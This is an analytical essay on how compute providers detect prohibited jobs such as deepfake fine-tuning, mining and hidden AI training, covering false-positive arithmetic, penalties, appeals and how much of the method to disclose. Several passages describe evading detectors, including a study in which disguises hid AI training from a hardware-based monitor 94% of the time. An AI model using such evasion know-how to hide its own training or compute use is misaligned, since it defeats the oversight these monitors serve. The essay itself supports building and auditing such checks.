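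These replies hold only if providers leave small customers alone. A provider that used identity checks to find people who fine-tune deepfake models would have to verify everyone who rents a single GPU, including students who use free notebooks. It would then know the name of a person who trained a model on a colleague's photographs, which would help the victim or the police after a complaint, but it still could not tell that person from other customers beforehand.

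## Deciding when a flag justifies action

A provider that knows who a tenant is can punish them for running a forbidden job, but it may also punish an innocent tenant by mistake. Such mistakes are much more likely than you would expect from the detector's accuracy, because forbidden jobs are rare.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 sessions a month, 100 of which break the rules, and its detector has a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. These rates are only illustrative, because Rahman and Tajdari measured them when using hardware readings to distinguish training from non-training.

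The detector in the example flags about 99 of the 100 forbidden sessions and 3,057 of the 99,900 permitted ones, so only about 3% of the flagged sessions are forbidden.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why. It is simplest in terms of odds. With recall r and false-positive rate f,

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × r / f.

Before the flag, the odds that a session is forbidden are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. The flag multiplies them by 0.989 / 0.0306 ≈ 32. The new odds are about 0.032 to 1, which is a probability of 0.032 / 1.032 ≈ 3.1%. A flag is strong evidence, but forbidden sessions are so rare that a flagged session is probably still allowed.

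On Rahman and Tajdari's own data, the same detector had a precision of 97.4%, mainly because 62% of their runs were training.

Their detector also gives each window of readings a score, its estimate of the probability of training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a compute provider to act only on high scores, to spare legitimate customers. But the probability that a high-scoring session is forbidden also depends on how common forbidden sessions are on the provider's platform. The researchers gave training and non-training equal weight when they trained the detector, so a well-calibrated score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 if both are equally common. If only one session in 1,000 is forbidden, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

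To reach 95% precision with this one check and the same recall, the provider would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005%, or one permitted session in 19,000. The provider would struggle to show that a detector meets this rate. If a test on n permitted sessions produces no false flags, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. The provider would therefore need to test about 58,000 permitted sessions without a false flag, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's data contained only 537 runs that were not training.

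In 2024, Modal reported "zero false positives" from its deliberately conservative rules for catching cryptocurrency miners. Modal did not say how many permitted jobs it had checked, so we can't infer a limit on the false positive rate from this claim. A provider may also not learn of a false positive unless the tenant complains.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged sessions, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags about 89 of the 99 forbidden sessions and 31 of the 3,057 permitted ones. Precision rises to 89 / (89 + 31) ≈ 74%. Equivalently, the second flag multiplies the odds that a session is forbidden, 0.032, by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, which gives about 2.9 to 1. However, the provider now misses 11 forbidden sessions instead of one.

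The provider can multiply the odds this way only if the second check is as accurate on sessions the first check flagged as on sessions in general, and often it won't be. Suppose the first check mostly misflags large batches of inference whose power use resembles training, and the second check is a probe that measures current in the GPU's power cable. The probe may well make the same mistake. If it wrongly flags 20% of the 3,057 permitted sessions instead of 1%, about 611 of them remain flagged, and precision falls from 74% to 13%.

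A provider can measure this overlap by investigating a random sample of the sessions that the first check flagged and counting how many of the permitted ones the second check also flags. The overlap is likely to be smaller when the two checks use different kinds of evidence, such as power readings and the contents of a picture folder.

### Which check comes first

If the provider requires both flags, the same 120 sessions remain whichever check it runs first, but the order determines how many people it searches. If one check uses hardware readings and the other scans tenants' pictures, a provider that starts with the hardware readings scans pictures from 3,156 sessions instead of all 100,000. Checks that are easy to run and reveal little should therefore come first, although in this example the provider still searches files from more than 3,000 sessions run by innocent tenants.

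Modal first applies rules to account data, such as the age of a tenant's GitHub account, and then examines how programs behave. It found that tightening the account rules always flagged more innocent people. A provider can tolerate a high false-positive rate in the first check only if it doesn't penalise anyone on that check alone.

Human review should come after the automated checks and before any severe penalty. If each review takes half an hour, the 120 sessions take 60 hours a month. Reviewing all 3,156 would take nearly 1,600 hours, or about ten full-time staff. Only one in 32 of those cases would be a forbidden session, so reviewers might start clearing cases out of habit. Reviewers also need evidence that the automated checks didn't use, such as the tenant's own explanation, because a reviewer who only rereads the same power readings will probably repeat the detector's mistake.

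### How alarms add up across a fleet

A monitor that runs continuously raises more false alarms as the number of GPUs grows. Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,140 false alarms an hour (10,000 / 8.8). If each took ten minutes to investigate, the provider would need about 190 people on duty day and night.

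But one alarm is too few to establish a rate. If alarms come at random, a monitor that would average anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 alarms over such a period could plausibly have raised exactly one. For 10,000 GPUs, that means about 30 to 6,300 false alarms an hour. A provider can't plan staffing around a range this wide, so it would first have to run the monitor on permitted work for much longer.

The number of alarms also depends on the threshold and alarm rule. The single alarm came while the GPU was idle, and when Kimpson tried other settings, the same idle recordings produced up to four. On a real fleet, alarms might also arrive together, since a software update that changed every GPU's power use could set off thousands of monitors at once.

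Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How sure a provider needs to be depends on what it is about to do. Let q be the probability that a flagged session is forbidden, B the harm that acting prevents if it is, and H the harm that acting causes if it isn't. On average, acting does more good than harm when qB > (1 − q)H, or

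q / (1 − q) > H / B.

After the first check alone, the odds on the left are 0.032, so the provider should act only if a mistake does less than about a thirtieth of the harm that a correct action prevents. That might be true of a polite warning. After both checks the odds are 2.9, which may be enough to justify stopping a process. But if the provider thinks wrongly closing an account is ten times as bad as letting one forbidden session continue, it needs odds of more than 10 to 1, or a precision of at least 91%. Nobody can measure B and H exactly, but a provider that closes accounts automatically implicitly assumes values for them.

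| Response | Harm to an innocent tenant | Can the provider undo it? | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Worry, and perhaps abandoning lawful work | Yes | Colab's 2022 message to DeepFaceLab users |
| Stopping the process | Loss of unsaved work, a missed deadline | Partly | Cryptnono's immediate kill |
| Suspending the account | No access to any project until staff decide | Mostly | A suspended molab account during the 14 days allowed for an appeal |
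| Closing the account | Permanent loss of access and files | Not once the files are gone | A molab account after 14 days without an appeal |

A warning of possible restrictions, like the one The Decoder reported on Colab, lets an innocent tenant explain, but it also gives a guilty one time to finish a 15-minute fine-tuning job and download the weights.

A better response to a short job may be to stop the process, keep the files and block downloads until someone has reviewed the case. An innocent tenant could then resume from the last saved copy of the weights. The files could otherwise be lost before the review, because Google, for example, deletes Colab virtual machines that have been idle for a while.

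Google later warned some Colab users that it might end their sessions without notice, not just restrict them. Someone running a web interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion reported the new message in *a new warning appears in colab*, a question on a programming forum. The user asked whether this could happen to a paying customer whose credit had run out, and Google replied that it could only offer a refund. According to its FAQ, Google doesn't end every session that matches its free-tier restrictions, so two tenants doing the same thing may be treated differently.

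Cryptnono kills a flagged process without warning. When 2i2c's engineers test the command-line detector, the only message is "Killed". This is harsh on an innocent researcher, but the detector stops only one process and doesn't affect the account.

Acting fast can also protect other tenants. Mybinder.org rents servers from a hosting company, and 2i2c explains that such companies block access when they suspect abuse. One tenant scanning other computers could therefore cause an outage for everyone, which makes B large and justifies acting on weaker evidence. 2i2c still introduced its anti-scanning tool on mybinder.org first, and planned to see how well it worked there before deciding whether to use it on its own public hubs.

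Modal separates the decision to kill a job from the decision to ban the tenant. It immediately kills any job that its program checks flag, then uses its servers to look up the tenant and determine whether to ban them. This is sensible, because wrongly killing a job harms the tenant much less than wrongly banning them. However, the ban can be automatic too, and Modal writes of banning "the offending user and all their friends". If "friends" means linked accounts, one mistake could affect several people.

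### Repeated flags and time to appeal

Many providers reserve their harshest penalties for repeat offenders. Google, for example, notifies users of its AI products when it has confirmed a violation of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, may restrict their accounts after repeated violations, and lets them appeal. The policy does not cover rented computing.

Requiring flags to be confirmed helps protect users from wrongful suspension. Suppose a provider instead suspends anyone who collects three unreviewed flags, and a student runs 50 permitted sessions in a year. If the false-positive rate is 3.06% and errors are independent, the student has about a one in five chance of being suspended that year. In practice, a detector that misclassifies the student's program as prohibited will probably do so every time, so the student could be suspended within a day.

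An appeal reduces the harm of a mistake only if the tenant can use it in time. Marimo gives molab users 14 calendar days to appeal, so a student who goes away for three weeks could lose everything without knowing about the suspension. Marimo sets no deadline for its reply. Keeping suspended accounts' data for longer would use some extra storage but would let marimo reverse its worst mistakes.

### Reports of wrongful flags

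Researchers complain of wrongful blocks, but most public complaints involve blocks for proxies, hacking tools or unspecified abuse, not prohibited training. Several of these complaints come from users of Hugging Face, which runs small AI apps called Spaces on its own machines.

In April 2026, Hugging Face paused an InstaDeepAI app that works out the sequences of protein fragments. According to *Space flagged as "abusive, reason trojan proxy" need help unblocking*, Hugging Face had labelled the app a "trojan proxy", a kind of software for relaying internet traffic. The app had worked before, and the user who asked for help found no errors in its logs. In *"Flagged as abusive" false positive on ZeroGPU Space*, another researcher, alberota, described the same thing happening to a demonstration of a conference paper on removing reflections from photographs. He suspected an automated system had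 made a mistake.

In two other cases, users blamed text that merely described something suspicious. In *Space flagged as abusive by mistake*, sunsc0rch had published a catalogue of about 270 security-testing tools and thought the technical terms in their descriptions had set off a filter. In *Space flagged as abusive (false positive)*, godzilla865 wrote that a scanner had matched a word in a documentation file, and that Hugging Face kept the app paused after he deleted the file. But his app had "proxy" in its name, so Hugging Face may have had better grounds than he admitted.

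These reports give only one side, and people who broke the rules also claim to be innocent. The threads don't show what Hugging Face decided. Other users mostly advised writing to its support address, but that doesn't always help. In *Unban me, please*, a banned user wrote that support had confirmed the ban was intentional but gave no reason.

Google's customers have reported similar trouble. Kaushi00 (2026), in *Global Account Restriction stuck after Project Reinstatement and Tax Verification*, wrote that Google restricted his cloud account on 1 April for "Abusive Activities" and reinstated his project on 10 April. The account restriction remained, so he was still locked out on 22 April. The reinstatement is the closest any provider in these reports came to admitting a mistake, and it shows that undoing a suspension can take more than one decision. In *Account Blocked after Google Codelab*,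 a user reported that Google suspended a project shortly after he had completed one of its official tutorials and, as instructed, deleted everything. He had appealed and was waiting for an answer.

A handful of complaints can't show how common such mistakes are. Google, marimo, Modal, Hugging Face and 2i2c don't appear to publish how many tenants they flag, how many appeal, or how many appeals succeed. 2i2c collects data on the processes that cryptnono kills, but according to its documentation, no dashboard displays that data yet. A count of kills also wouldn't show how many were mistakes.

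Appeal figures would help, but they would probably make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a provider suspends the tenants behind all 120 sessions that both checks flagged, and 31 of them are innocent. If only ten of the 31 appeal, and all ten succeed, the provider might conclude that 110 of its 120 suspensions were correct, a precision of 92%, when the actual precision is 74%. To estimate the actual precision, it would have to investigate a random sample of all the suspensions, including those that were never appealed.

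## How much of the detection method to disclose

A provider can publish how many tenants it flags without explaining how it finds them. Describing the detector is riskier, because evaders will read the description. But without some description, a tenant can't tell what to say in an appeal, and nobody outside the company can check how often the detector is wrong.

### Why providers keep their methods secret

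In 2022, when Google had just begun warning DeepFaceLab users, a spokesperson said that the company "cannot disclose specific methods as counterparties can take advantage of the knowledge" to evade detection, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by eMarketer.

In Colab's April 2026 FAQ, Google says it can't be more specific because "bad actors try to take advantage of the compute subsidies Colab offers". This explains why Google hides the checks that protect free computing, but it is a weaker reason to hide the checks for deepfakes, since by 2024 the deepfake ban also covered paying users. Google doesn't publish Colab's usage limits either, partly because they change over time.

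2i2c publishes cryptnono's code but encrypts its list of banned strings, because a public list would make evasion easy. It also encrypts the script that generates the list, presumably because anyone with the script could work out much of the list.

2i2c promises the communities it serves that they can leave and run their hubs themselves. If a departing community needs the secret list, 2i2c will explain what is on it and how to keep it up to date. Each community that takes the list is another possible source of a leak.

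Cryptnono's method for detecting Monero mining is fully public, but a miner who knows that it looks for changes to the processor's rounding mode still has to make those changes to get valid answers.

### The case for openness

A tenant can't easily contest a penalty without knowing what caused it. In 2022, Google warned DeepFaceLab users and referred them to the FAQ, but didn't tell them which rule they might have broken. Google hadn't announced its deepfake rule, so some of them may not have known about it. A student building a deepfake detector would have a good explanation, but might not realise that the deepfake rule was the problem.

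Secrecy can also hide the fact that a detector is much less accurate for some tenants than for others. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of permitted jobs overall, but 10% of those that use medical images. If these medical jobs are 5% of the permitted total, the detector wrongly flags only about 0.5% of the rest. A permitted medical job is then about 19 times as likely as any other permitted job to be flagged, which the overall rate doesn't show. The provider could discover this by calculating the rate for each type of job, but outsiders would have only scattered complaints to go on.

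A secret method may not stay secret, either. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) warns that information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often learn how it works from its decisions. Colab users did roughly this in 2022, when they noticed that Google's warning appeared for DeepFaceLab but not for FaceSwap.

People sometimes organise to uncover a secret method. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German project that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

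### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long had an answer to this problem. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can easily change, should need to stay secret.

Modern encryption follows this principle. Public standards describe the methods in full, so researchers anywhere can look for flaws. Trying every possible 128-bit key at a billion keys a second would take about 10²² years. If a key leaks, its users pick a new one at random, so the old key gives no clue to the new one.

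A classifier has no such part. It learns its weights and thresholds from recordings of real jobs. If someone steals the classifier, the provider can train another, but probably on many of the same recordings, so the new one is likely to share some of the old one's weaknesses.

Cryptnono's encrypted list resembles a cryptographic key in that 2i2c can replace it without changing the published code. Unlike a key, which can be any random number, the list has to contain text that real miners use, so a new list would have to repeat much of the old one.

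Evaders can also learn more from trial and error than codebreakers can. A wrong key to a good cipher gives no sign of how close it was to the right one, but a tenant whose prohibited job runs undisturbed has some evidence that its disguise works.

The principle is still a useful test for detectors. A provider can ask how much forbidden work it would still catch if its method became public. The Monero detector would probably still catch almost all of it, but the command-line detector would probably catch only the work of people who hadn't looked up the method.

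### When the evader knows the detector

Rahman and Tajdari came close to running this test on their hardware-reading detector. In the fifth round of their study, the evader could examine the fourth-round detector and design disguises to defeat it. The most successful disguise escaped detection 94% of the time, although the detector recognised at least one of the others every time. The researchers compare this to a developer infiltrating a regulator and stealing its classifier.

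It is hard to say how much of the 94% came from knowing the detector. In the second round, before the evader had this access, one disguise had already escaped the existing detector 80% of the time. But the same two researchers built the detector and the disguises in every round, so their evader always knew more than a stranger would. A stranger might take a long time to find the best disguise, or never find it.

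The researchers then retrained the detector. It recognised every white-box disguise in its training data, and it detected between 43% and 87% of the AI training hidden by white-box disguises they had held out.

Retraining the detector is the closest a provider can come to changing a key, but it is less effective. A stolen key is useless once its owner has replaced it, whereas disguises designed for the old detector still escaped the retrained one 13 to 57% of the time. The reported results don't include a further round in which the evader also had the retrained detector, and detection might then have fallen again.

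Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless released their detector, along with the code for their disguises, and invited other researchers to defeat it and publish how they did so. This makes sense for a research project, because they can use each new disguise to improve the detector. A provider that adopted the released version unchanged would give every tenant the advantage the evader had in the fifth round. The provider could retrain the detector on its own recordings and keep the new version private, but the retraining results suggest that this would protect it only partly.

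### Detection as a game

Researchers have studied this contest mathematically since before cloud computing was common. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can change forbidden messages but not innocent ones, and each change has a cost. It disguises a message only if

cost of the cheapest successful disguise < gain from escaping detection.

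Their classifier adds up points for suspicious features and flags anything above a limit. Suppose a forbidden training job scores 8 and the limit is 5, so the evader has to remove at least 3 points. One change removes 2 points and delays the job by an hour. Another removes 2 points and delays it by two hours, and a third removes 4 points but delays it by six. Combining the first two changes avoids detection with the shortest delay, so the evader will make them if escaping detection is worth a three-hour delay.

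The classifier can make the same calculation. If a case looks innocent, it can allow for the chance that the case is a forbidden one in its easiest disguise. In tests on spam, Dalvi and colleagues found that a classifier that did this could greatly outperform an ordinary one. Their model assumes that each side knows what the other loses by each choice, and that the adversary knows exactly how the classifier works. They admit that this is unlikely, though each side may be able to make a rough guess.

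Hardt and colleagues assume instead that the classifier is public and that everyone it judges can respond. For example, if a school favours children whose parents own many books, parents can buy books that nobody reads. In their model, acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected changes their features whenever this costs less than the 2 they gain by being accepted. If the school knows what books cost, it can compensate by requiring more of them.

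The researchers tested this approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates of how much each change would hurt them were inaccurate. Some changes hurt spammers because they defeat the purpose of the spam. For example, a message meant to spread a link to malware is of little use without the link.

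How well this applies to compute platforms depends on how much it costs to disguise a job. A detector can remain useful even if its method is public when disguise is expensive, as it is for Monero miners and frontier developers. But if disguise is cheap, as it is for a 15-minute fine-tuning job, the provider would have to compensate with a detector so strict that it also stopped many permitted jobs.

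Even a provider that knew all the costs might be unable to compute the best detector. Hardt and colleagues proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve, is also hard. These results concern worst cases, so providers may still find good detectors by trial and error.

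### When secrecy lowers accuracy

Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens when a classifier designed to be public is kept secret. Suppose a bank wants to approve loan applicants with a score of 50 or more, and anyone can easily add up to 10 points without becoming a better borrower. The bank therefore sets its cutoff at 60. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone who starts at 50 or more can reach it, and nobody else can. If it keeps the cutoff secret, an applicant with 53 points might guess that 57 is enough, stop there and be rejected.

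The researchers call the resulting loss the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when secret − error rate when public.

One study tested the effect of keeping a classifier secret, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who learned about the classifier from earlier decisions. Secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about four after they had seen 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, roughly half of the deserving applicants whom the public classifier would have approved were rejected. The study also gave an artificial example in which secrecy improved accuracy.

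In the bank example, the loss comes from deserving applicants who try to meet the limit and miss. Tenants running permitted jobs seldom try to meet a detector's limits. A researcher training a tumour classifier, for example, does not adjust the GPU's power draw to satisfy a detector. If only people with forbidden jobs try to adapt, keeping a given detector secret can't make it less accurate. Secrecy may lead an evader to guess wrongly and get caught, but it doesn't affect permitted jobs. In this respect, compute platforms are closer to the spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues than to the bank.

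Honest tenants do adapt to rules, however. A student who knows that Colab's free tier excludes a certain kind of program can avoid running it. Colab's unpublished usage limits are more like the bank's secret one. Google advises users to close unused tabs and avoid GPUs they don't need, but users have to guess how much they can use before reaching a limit. So the research gives providers a good reason to publish their rules and limits, even if they keep secret the features their detectors use.

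### Disclosing part of the method

Providers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and they can combine them.

| Option | Benefit to honest tenants | What an evader learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing rules and error rates | They know what is forbidden and how often flags are wrong | Little about how to disguise a job | Outsiders can't verify the figures |
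| Confidential outside audit | Someone independent checks the detector | Nothing, unless the auditor leaks it | The results go out of date |
| Changing or randomised checks | Little directly | That the provider may check any job | A single short job will often escape |
| Limited detail in warnings | They have something specific to answer | The general kind of evidence used | Many warnings together reveal more |

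Error rates are most useful when the provider reports them separately for different kinds of permitted work, which would expose a problem like the one with medical images. A provider that worries about encouraging evaders could leave out its recall and publish only its false-positive rate and precision.

An auditor could verify these figures by running the detector on permitted jobs that the provider had never seen. If the detector wrongly flagged none of 3,000 representative jobs, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate was below about 0.1%. The auditor could also study the detector, disguise prohibited code to evade it, and publish only the share of disguised code that it caught. Google, marimo, Modal and 2i2c do not appear to have published an audit of this kind. An audit would also need to be repeated as the detector changed. 2i2c, for example, constantly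 changes its list.

Random checks come closest to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle, because the provider makes a new secret choice each time. If the provider announces that it will closely examine a random 5% of jobs, someone who runs 20 forbidden jobs has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of having at least one examined, however much they know about the system. But someone who needs only one short fine-tuning job has a 95% chance of avoiding examination. Even when a forbidden job is selected, the provider will catch it only if the examination can recognize disguised training code.

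A provider could also choose at random between two detectors. If a disguise always escapes the first but escapes the second 20% of the time, it escapes 60% of the time overall. This helps only if the detectors have different weaknesses.

The provider might name several possible detectors without saying which one it uses. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies how to choose the set to reveal and proves that finding the best set is NP-hard in general.

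Warnings could be much more informative without revealing exactly what the detector looks for. A provider could name the rule, the process and the broad kind of evidence, such as program files or uploaded pictures, but leave out the exact string or threshold. The student building a deepfake detector could then explain why DeepFaceLab was on the disk. Cryptnono already records the matching string for staff, so a reviewer could check the tenant's explanation against that string without showing it to the tenant.

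### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

In the EU, providers may have to give a tenant some explanation. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting providers to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they impose certain restrictions because information supplied by a user is illegal or breaks their terms. Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission explains that this includes restrictions on a user's profile as well as on content.

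The Act defines hosting as storing information for users at their request, and its preamble gives cloud computing as an example. Some companies that rent out computers accept that the Act covers them. Advanced Hosting, which rents out dedicated servers and cloud machines, says in its *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) that it is subject to the Act as a hosting provider. Amazon's cloud business has also published reports under the Act, according to AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The duties therefore appear to apply to at least those compute providers that store tenants' files.

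It is less clear whether they cover every penalty for prohibited training. If a provider suspends a tenant because it found a face-swapping program on the disk, it is acting on information the tenant supplied, and Article 17 fits well. If the provider suspends a tenant because power readings suggest training on an inference-only service, it could argue that it is punishing an activity rather than acting on stored information. AWS and Advanced Hosting both store files and host websites, so their reports don't settle this.

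Where Article 17 applies, the provider must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated means. It doesn't have to publish its code or thresholds. A warning with the limited detail described above might therefore be enough, but a bare accusation of "abuse" probably would not be.

The Act also requires public reports, which, according to the European Commission, must include the accuracy and error rate of automated content moderation. Small companies are generally exempt from reporting, but they must still give reasons to the users they restrict. A company could meet the reporting duty with figures that combine phishing sites, malware and prohibited training. A tenant flagged for deepfake training would then not know how often such flags are wrong.
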